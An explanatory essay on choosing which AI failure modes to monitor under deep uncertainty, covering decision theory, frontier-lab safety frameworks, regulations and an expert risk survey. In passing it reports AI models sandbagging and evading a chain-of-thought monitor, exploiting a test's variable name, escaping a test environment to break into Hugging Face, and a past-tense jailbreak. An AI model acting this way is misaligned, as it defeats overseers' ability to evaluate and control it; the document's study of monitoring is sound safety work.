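# Choosing which AI failure modes to monitor when probabilities are deeply uncertain

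## What has to be decided, and what is deep uncertainty?

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out how it might cause harm, or already does, early enough for someone to act. AI companies, regulators and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up test models before release and watch them afterwards. None of them can look for every possible harm, so each has to choose which ones to look for. Decision theory studies how people do and should choose among actions whose results depend on things outside their control. It is hard to apply here because many of the possible harms have never occurred and informed people differ widely about how likely they are.

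Suppose a safety team at an AI company has one budget for the coming year, which covers a few staff, some computing time and some money for outside experts. The team has listed forty ways the company's next model could do damage, but it can study only perhaps eight of them properly. Some of the forty happen every day, such as the model inventing a fact that a user then relies on. Others have never happened, such as the model giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The team has to decide how to split the budget among them.

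Each item on the team's list is a *failure mode*, a distinct way in which an AI system or its use could cause harm. This includes misuse, such as using a model that works exactly as its designers intended to write a convincing scam email. An *evaluation* is a test run on a model to learn what it can do or tends to do. *Monitoring* means all repeated effort to detect a failure mode or its warning signs, including both evaluations and observation of systems in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "continuous monitoring" more narrowly, for the automated watching and controlling of deployed systems, and lists evaluations separately. The broader definition is used here because both activities draw on the same budget and a team that did only one of them would miss things. Bengio and colleagues describe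 an experiment with language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard tests, so someone had to look for this particular failure to detect it.

### Detection and response

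Monitoring prevents harm only if the monitor catches the failure or its precursor, someone with authority acts in time, and the action works. Suppose a team's monitoring catches 80 percent of cases, and the company's response prevents 62.5 percent of the harm in those cases. Together they prevent 0.8 × 0.625, or half, of the harm. If nobody at the company responds to the alarm, they prevent none, however good the detector is. The useful quantity for comparing uses of the budget is therefore the *loss averted*, which is the expected harm that a given share of monitoring effort prevents through the response it allows.

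Developers and regulators can decide in advance how to respond to a finding. Bengio and colleagues list risk thresholds, which are limits that trigger specific actions when a model crosses them, and if-then commitments, in which a developer commits to managing risks in stated ways as its models become more capable. They also report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. These developers acted because of the uncertainty, since the tests had not established that the models would provide such help.

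A monitor that detects no failures is rather weak evidence of safety. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not make the risk low, especially when the team had little time or access. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. A team that finds no failure may therefore be unable to tell whether the failure is absent or the test was poor.

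### The evidence dilemma

A team deciding whether to wait for clearer probabilities faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects comes in slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing much about their systems that outsiders do not. Competition between companies makes it worse, as do slow institutions, since major legislation typically takes years while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

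The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) already describes the dilemma and a partial remedy. Companies and governments were then developing early warning systems, some of which trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. These systems postpone part of the decision, but someone still has to choose which warnings to watch for.

The dilemma is slightly different for a monitoring team. Looking for a failure is a much milder step than banning a product, and the team can reverse it next year, so acting early is less risky. But monitoring also produces much of the evidence. If nobody watches a failure mode, it stays poorly understood, and next year's team will have no better grounds for ranking it than this year's had. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence that is already uneven. There is now solid empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media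 and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but people rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"We don't know the probability" can mean several quite different things, and the choice of method depends on which one a speaker means.

The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated chances that people can measure from chances that they cannot. He kept the word *risk* for cases where someone knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience. He used *uncertainty* for cases where nobody knows this, usually because the situation is too singular to belong to any group. An insurer can pool ten thousand houses. Nobody can pool ten thousand first releases of a new kind of AI system. Everyday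 AI failures come fairly close to Knight's risk: a developer with records of a million conversations can count how often its model invented a legal citation. (Even then the records concern the old model, and the team wants to know about the next one.)

John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in his 1937 article *The General Theory of Employment*. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His truly uncertain matters included the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention and the prospect of a European war. Of these he wrote, "We simply do not know." The war came within three years. People who dismiss a failure mode as speculative sometimes forget that an event can be likely even when its probability can't be calculated.

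Knight and Keynes both noticed that people act even when they can't measure the probabilities. Knight observed that in a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct, because a person turns an opinion into so many successes in so many trials and then treats it like any other probability. Keynes described much the same habit more critically. He thought practical people overlook their ignorance and behave as if they had properly added up every advantage and disadvantage, each multiplied by its probability. Those who want the team to estimate a number anyway and those who want it to do without one still disagree mainly about whether this habit is good sense or self-deception.

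A probability can be partly known. A team may be unable to give an exact probability for a failure but still be confident that it lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. This can be called *bounded uncertainty*. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, uses "ambiguity" for partial ignorance of the relevant probabilities, and warns that writers differ on where partial ignorance begins and ends. A range like this rules out the values outside it but gives no reason to think the middle is more likely than the edges, so taking the midpoint as a best guess adds an assumption.

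All of this assumes that the team can name the failure, which it cannot do under *ignorance of the outcomes themselves*. Knight also allowed for this, describing events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgement. Bengio and colleagues state that testing before release cannot anticipate all future failure modes. In their example, researchers got harmful requests past a model's safety training by rephrasing them in the past tense. No team could have given this failure a probability before anyone had thought of it. Dividing a budget among the listed failures does nothing about the unlisted ones unless the team reserves some effort for open-ended searching.

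### Deep uncertainty

The term *deep uncertainty* describes most of this problem. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of very long-range policy from the American research institute RAND, applies the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models of how the main forces at work relate to one another, the probability distributions for the key variables in those models, and the value to place on the different outcomes. RAND's current introduction to the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uses the same three parts.

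The monitoring team can easily have all three problems. It may lack a model that links test results to harm. For example, it may not know how much an AI system that answers questions about pathogens as well as a virologist does would help a novice make a weapon. Its members may not agree on the probability that anyone would try. They may also disagree about how to weigh a hundred thousand small frauds against a slight chance of mass death, and no experiment will settle that because it is a question of values.

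Because the definition includes the words "cannot agree", a team that has to act on expert advice can be deeply uncertain even when none of the experts is. For example, one expert might put the chance of a failure at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 20, with each quite sure of their estimate.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, defines deep uncertainty more loosely and includes incomplete information about which actions are available now or later. Read strictly, that definition would cover nearly every decision, since complete information is rare, so it seems better to treat deep uncertainty as a matter of degree. According to Helgeson, the research starts from the idea that uncertainty is sometimes so severe that the standard advice, to pick the action with the best probability-weighted average result, serves people poorly. Lempert and colleagues responded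 with robust decision making, a method for finding plans that do reasonably well across many scenarios. Defenders of the standard advice would say that a rough probability is still better than none.

### Options, states and losses

A team has to put the problem into a definite form before it can apply any method. Helgeson separates this structuring from the choice that follows, and points out that theorists usually start with problems that are already structured.

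A decision problem is usually set out as a table. The rows are *options*, the things the decision maker could do, and the columns are *states*, the ways the world might be that affect how the options turn out. Each cell holds the consequence of one option in one state. In an example of Bradley's, a person with an appointment can walk or take a bus. Walking gets them there a little late whatever the traffic, while the bus gets them there early if the traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. The states must cover every possibility without overlapping. In the standard theory, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, they must also be causally independent of what the decision maker does.

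To meet that last requirement, a state can be the probability that the failure would have if nobody monitored it. The team does not know this number, and how it splits the budget does not change it. The more obvious states, "the harm happens" and "the harm does not happen", do not meet the requirement, because monitoring is meant to change which of them comes true.

A *loss* is the size of a harm on some common scale, and the *expected loss* is the loss multiplied by its probability. An option is *dominated* if some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Rejecting a dominated option requires no probabilities, so dominance is the one test that works at any depth of uncertainty. But it often can't decide between the options. For example, neither walking nor the bus dominates, because each is better in one kind of traffic.

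### An example with two failures

A small example is enough to compare the methods for dividing a budget. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real AI failure.

A team has two failure modes to watch. The familiar one has a probability of 0.6 and would cause a loss of 20, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12. Spending the whole budget on it would avert half of that, or 6. The speculative one would cause a loss of 1,000. The team knows only that this failure's probability *p* is between 0.001 and 0.05, so its expected loss is 1,000*p*, which is between 1 and 50. Spending the whole budget on it would also avert half, or 500*p*, which is between 0.5 and 25.

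Let *d* be the share of the budget that goes to the speculative failure, so that 1 − *d* goes to the familiar one. The loss averted is then

$$A(d,p) = 6(1-d) + 500pd$$

The options are the values of *d* from 0 to 1, and the states are the values of *p* in the range. This table gives the loss averted for three of the options in five of the states.

| Share to the speculative failure | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.005 | *p* = 0.012 | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.05 |
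|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 6 | 8 | 15.5 |
| *d* = 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 10 | 25 |

The middle column is where the better target changes. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$A(d,p) = 6 + (500p - 6)\,d$$

The bracket is what the team gains by moving the whole budget from the familiar failure to the speculative one. It is zero when 500*p* = 6, or *p* = 0.012. At that value, both failures have an expected loss of 12 and every split averts exactly 6. Moving any of the budget to the speculative failure reduces the loss averted if *p* is lower than 0.012 and increases it if *p* is higher.

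So to choose the better target, the team only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 0.012. Climate planners use the same approach. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply in which the analysts started from the requirement that the reservoirs meet demand with 95 percent reliability, then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make them fall short. This reduced a large space of possible climates to two states, roughly "too dry" and "wet enough". Helgeson also points out a drawback, that very different situations end up under one label. Values of 0.013 and 0.05 for *p* are both above the team's threshold, but moving the whole budget to the speculative failure gains 0.5 in the first case and 19 in the second.

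The team also can't tell from the range whether the true value is more likely to be above or below 0.012. A little over a fifth of the interval from 0.001 to 0.05 lies below 0.012 on an ordinary scale, but nearly two thirds of it does on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal lengths, so the step from 0.001 to 0.002 is as long as the step from 0.02 to 0.04. A team that decides to treat all the values in the range alike therefore still has to choose which scale to use.

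The example is simpler than the real problem. It puts all harms on one scale, which rules out disagreement about values. It assumes that everyone accepts the model, including the claim that the full budget averts half of either loss. It also assumes that half the budget does half as much good, whereas in practice people probably learn more from the first few tests of a failure mode than from the last few, which would favour spreading the effort around. And it leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. Of the three parts of the definition by Lempert and colleagues, the example keeps only the unknown probability, and the team still has a range for it.

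Dominance removes some plans. Spending 30 percent of the budget on each failure and leaving the rest unspent averts 1.8 + 150*p*, while splitting the full budget evenly averts 3 + 250*p*, which is more at every value of *p*. A plan that spends the whole budget on the speculative failure but gives nobody the authority to act on the results averts nothing in any state, so watching the familiar failure dominates it. But dominance removes none of the plans that spend the whole budget and lead to a response. The difference in loss averted between any two splits is the difference in their *d* multiplied by 500*p* − 6. This changes sign at *p* = 0.012, well inside the range the team cannot rule out, so each split is better than the other for some values of *p* in that range.

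## How do AI developers and regulators choose what to monitor now?

Unlike in the example, developers and regulators rarely calculate how to split a budget, and mostly draw up lists of risks. A risk on the list gets regular tests and a planned response if a test goes badly, while other risks get whatever attention is left. Much of the choice therefore depends on how risks get onto the list.

One of the most explicit published rules for choosing what to monitor is in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses to decide which capabilities to test and what safeguards a model needs. The first version dates from December 2023 and the second from April 2025. OpenAI promised another revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform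 for sharing AI models, during testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a major new model, still used the April 2025 categories in September.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sorts capabilities, meaning things a model can do, because one capability can lead to many failure modes. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help a criminal gang, or it could break out of its own test environment. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

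- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path by which the capability leads to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools that existed before frontier AI (OpenAI suggests 2021 as the baseline).
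- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Three capabilities meet OpenAI's criteria for monitoring: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two danger thresholds for each, High and Critical, and measures the capabilities for every deployment that could plausibly reach one. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one or carry out the whole process without people. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but stayed below High in self-improvement.

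None of the five criteria is a probability. They treat a harm with a 1 in 20 chance the same as one with a 1 in 100,000 chance, as long as both have a plausible causal path. The framework therefore most resembles a severity cut-off with extra conditions. In the example with two failures, a cut-off anywhere between 20 and 1,000 would include the speculative failure and exclude the familiar one, whatever the value of *p*. If the speculative failure also lacked a good test, the framework would track neither failure.

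OpenAI has other safety work for harms below the cut-off. It says it set the cut-off high so that the most severe risks would get attention proportionate to their size. But the framework has no rule for dividing money between its other safety work and the Tracked Categories, and the monitoring team from the previous section would need one.

OpenAI considers the likelihood of severe harm later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a release. This assessment accounts for the safeguards and the ways people might get around them. OpenAI's published standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't specify how small the remaining probability has to be.

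### What the criteria leave out

Five more capabilities could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria, and OpenAI calls these Research Categories:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests from in real use, usually by doing deliberately worse
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources
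- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code
- nuclear and radiological capability

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for the capabilities in this group, and to publish summaries where it can. OpenAI says a capability may belong in this group because nobody can measure it rigorously yet, or because it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks.

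The nuclear case is the clearest. A nuclear attack could easily exceed the severity cut-off, but OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting because the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified. The company still tests whether its models refuse requests for help with such weapons. It also mentions physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. This is one of the few places where OpenAI uses an argument about probability to sort risks.

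OpenAI does not state which of its two reasons applies to sandbagging, but both plausibly do. A model that hides its abilities harms nobody directly, but it can make every other test unreliable. If sandbagging cut the earlier team's detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, the same response would prevent a quarter of the harm instead of half. That loss would apply to every failure mode whose test the model had learned to fail on purpose. A filter that assesses capabilities one at a time, by their direct harm, will therefore tend to undervalue work on sandbagging.

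By September 2026 OpenAI was testing for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. For Astra's system card, researchers told the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A second system monitored Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for signs of sandbagging. When the researchers also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions that Astra had got wrong on purpose. It caught nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

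These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but not how often it would sandbag unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its agent tests, in which the model takes a series of actions by itself.

So OpenAI has measured sandbagging despite its research status, but sandbagging still has no threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI plans to either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Both responses are sensible, but neither is as firm as the rule that a model rated High cannot be released without safeguards.

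The *Undermining safeguards* category has a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that reached the High threshold for AI research but not for cybersecurity would trigger security controls but no safeguards against misalignment. However, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any Tracked Category, so the gap is smaller than it appears from the main table of thresholds.

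Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025, arguing that it does not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. The company now handles it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether harm is judged by its total or by single events. A slow loss of trust in elections might do enormous damage in total without producing an event that kills thousands of people, and the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable makes it hard to include such a failure mode in the framework.

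### Lists that come from the law

California and the European Union have brought some of these risks back into consideration by naming them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious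 incidents.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, providers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. They must also look for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. To decide which of these are systemic, they consider factors such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. They then estimate both the probability and the severity of each risk they have identified.

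In principle, this design is better than a fixed list alone, because a provider cannot drop a named risk for lack of a good test and must still search for unnamed ones. It does not guarantee that the provider will search thoroughly.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to both sets of rules and covers the EU's four named risks. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now has two lists with different criteria for including a risk.

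The two documents set very different severity thresholds. The newer document includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The monetary thresholds differ by a factor of at least 200, so a cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be well above the first and a small fraction of the second. Neither document explains why its threshold shouldn't be ten times higher or lower, although a team that monitors only risks above the threshold relies heavily on where it is set.

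Probability also plays a larger part in the governance framework. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. However, it describes its risk tiers mostly by what a model can do, and the top tiers for biology and cybersecurity closely match the Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not state how likely it thinks an attack would be once a model reached a given tier.

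The document's loss-of-control tiers also cover behaviour that the Preparedness Framework leaves to research. A Tier 1 model may subtly underperform in tests when instructed to, and a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

OpenAI gives less attention to manipulation, which it is still in the early stages of learning to assess. It believes that monitoring deployed systems may work better for this risk than testing models before release. This is plausible because an influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repeated messages, most of which are absent from a laboratory test. Because the EU included manipulation in its list of risks, OpenAI has to account for it publicly, even though it has no mature evaluation for it.

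### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind (2025) says its Frontier Safety Framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. The company sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. It reserves its strictest measures for the threats identified by these levels. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

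Taken literally, allocating effort in proportion to severity is *impact weighting*, which gives little or no weight to how probable each failure is. Google DeepMind probably doesn't follow this strictly, because it also decides explicitly whether each risk is acceptable, and it's hard to see how anyone could do that without some view of how likely the harm is.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, used a two-level list much like OpenAI's. It set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and for automating AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a subject for further investigation. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity as a measurable risk that spring.

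| Scheme | How a risk gets in | Closest decision rule | Where probability comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Meets all five criteria | Severity cut-off, limited to what OpenAI can measure | Only as "plausible", then as a judgement about safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Falls under one of four named risks | Fixed list, then likelihood and severity | Estimates for three of the four, with tiers based mainly on capability |
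| EU Code of Practice | Is one of four named risks, or the provider finds it | Fixed list plus a search, then likelihood and severity | After selection, in whatever form the provider chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Is a listed kind of incident above the harm threshold | Fixed list with a severity cut-off | Only as "foreseeable and material" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Could lead to severe harm at a critical capability level | Impact weighting | In judging whether a risk is acceptable |

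In all five schemes, numerical probability plays little or no part in deciding which risks go on the list. When a company does estimate probabilities, it does so for risks already listed.

### Should a risk have to be measurable?

OpenAI requires measurability for mostly practical reasons. Its safeguards depend on thresholds, so it needs to be able to tell when a model has crossed one. The company also releases models more often than it used to, so it wants automated tests that can keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, describes the Tracked Categories as the areas with "mature evaluations".

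Another reason for the measurability criterion, which OpenAI does not give, follows from how it treats doubtful results. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI was tightening security around Astra and pausing some internal work because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, but gives no probability. The governance framework describes the same practice in general terms, saying that where OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. This cautious rule works only where a test could rule the danger out. Nobody can rule out a failure they have no way of testing for, so a developer that applied the rule to every imaginable failure would have to restrict every model it made. The measurability criterion avoids this by limiting the rule to failures that can be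 measured.

The example with two failures also gives some support to the criterion. In that example, the full budget would avert half of either loss. Suppose instead that the only test for the speculative failure catches 10 percent of cases, and that the response still prevents 62.5 percent of the harm in those cases. The full budget then averts 0.1 × 0.625 × 1,000*p*, or 62.5*p*. Even if *p* is 0.05, the highest value the team considers possible, this is about 3.1, compared with 6 for the familiar failure. At that value of *p*, the test would have to catch a little over 19 percent of cases for the speculative failure to be the better target.

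But the same calculation also shows why the criterion shouldn't be yes-or-no. A failure mode's priority should fall in proportion to how poor its test is, and a test that misses many cases can still be worth running if the harm is large enough. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the 10 percent test would avert 31 at the top of the range, far more than monitoring the familiar failure would. The calculation also covers only one year, so it leaves out the value of work that makes next year's test better, which is the purpose of the Research Categories.

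The objection that measurability favours whatever is easy to test is therefore partly right. How easy a failure is to test for has little to do with how likely or harmful it is. The preference can also sustain itself, because developers build up thresholds, baselines and experienced staff for the capabilities they test routinely. They have none of these for capabilities still in research, which makes those easier to neglect. OpenAI's answer is that research can lead it to track a capability later. The sandbagging tests are some evidence that this research is being done, though they have not yet led to a threshold.

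Calling the Tracked Categories "measurable" also overstates how solid their tests are. To judge whether Astra could help design a new pathogen, OpenAI used four evaluations. One had the model predict mutations in viruses that infect bacteria. Another had it predict which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, using results from modified viruses that cannot reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges that these tasks are less directly relevant to a threat than designing an actual pathogen would be. Three of the evaluations were new, and OpenAI says it was difficult to set their thresholds, for which it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds. OpenAI was also retiring an older test, partly because earlier versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from a variable whose name contained "single_true".

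The biology tests still have some value as proxies, and monitoring a new danger usually has to start with proxies. Telling a model to sandbag and checking whether a monitor notices is also a proxy, and not an obviously worse one. The line between the Tracked and Research categories seems to reflect a judgement about how mature a field of testing is more than a difference in what people can measure.

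OpenAI has also begun to collect failures that fit no predefined category. In September 2026 it introduced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The scheme can pick up failures nobody thought to list, but only after they have happened at least once.

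The Hugging Face break-in was a different kind of miss, because OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity and had tests for it. But it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). So OpenAI had after all relied on a judgement about likelihood, a mistaken one, to decide what to monitor.

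OpenAI has since relied less on that kind of judgement, and now monitors whole categories of runs whether or not anyone expects a particular run to go wrong. It monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitors every use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to run, though this varies widely between workloads.

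## How well are the probabilities of AI failures known?

A team choosing what to monitor can find many published probabilities of AI failures. Almost all are people's estimates, because the most severe failures have never happened and there are no records to count. Researchers have asked AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public, and their answers often differ by a factor of ten or more.

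### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 kinds of AI risk by surveying 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

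Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

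Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
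| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems able to cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. With mitigations, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent: the three in the table (11 or 12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). The other 19 stayed above 5 percent.

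The severity scores are nearly tied even though the chances of catastrophe differ much more, partly because the scale compresses large differences in deaths. One to 99 deaths scores 3 and more than a million scores 5, so an outcome at least ten thousand times worse adds only two points. A team that ranked risks by average severity would therefore give catastrophes very little extra weight.

### What the interval leaves out

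The interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities looks fairly narrow, and it would be easy to read it as the range of expert opinion. It actually describes uncertainty about the panel's average, meaning how much that average might have changed if Saeri and colleagues had happened to recruit other experts of the same kind. For *n* people whose answers have a standard deviation of *s*, which is a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average, the interval extends on each side by roughly

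$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

So if four times as many experts had answered and disagreed just as much, the interval would have been half as wide.

The formula also works backwards. On the panel, 120 experts claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities, and the interval extends about 4.75 points on each side. If all 120 gave ratings, *s* was about 26.5 percentage points. For competitive dynamics, with 68 experts, it was about 20. (If some of them skipped the question, the true figures are a little lower.)

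The standard deviation of 26.5 is larger than the average of 21.5. Since nobody can give an answer below zero, the answers must have been lopsided, with many low ones and some very high ones. For example, if 96 experts had answered 8 percent and 24 had answered 75 percent, the average and interval would be close to the published ones, even though no expert had answered anything near 21.5 percent. The real answers were surely less tidy, but Saeri and colleagues do report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes. The experts broadly agreed that typical harm would be "substantial", but differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. They also disagreed more about risks with no history to go on, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks like cybercrime.

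With enough experts, the confidence interval for their combined estimate would shrink almost to nothing, whether or not they were right. Even the spread between individual experts' estimates leaves out any mistake they all share.

### What the experts were estimating

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as averaged beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. Nobody has checked whether the panel's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that, for example, events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. The panel's members specialise in AI risk but have no established record of forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 experts known to have been invited, 163 took part. Asking people only about their own specialities may also have raised the estimates, although specialists' ratings placed overreliance on AI only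 twentieth for severity, while it came eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list.

The "catastrophic" category is also broad. It groups a million deaths with $100 billion of losses and "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues suggest might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, this would count as catastrophic even in a future where society was flourishing. A loss of $50 billion fits no category, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

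The wide range of losses within the top severity category matters more for dividing a budget than the differences in probability do. That category covers financial losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so a 21.5 percent chance of a loss in it could mean an expected loss of $21.5 billion or $2.15 trillion, a hundredfold difference. The 18 risks at or above 10 percent differ in probability by a factor of only about two.

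One of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems that might be able to suffer, did not fit the survey because none of the survey's ten areas of harm covers AI systems as possible victims. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the column on human rights, and several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left this risk out of their charts and warn against treating its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

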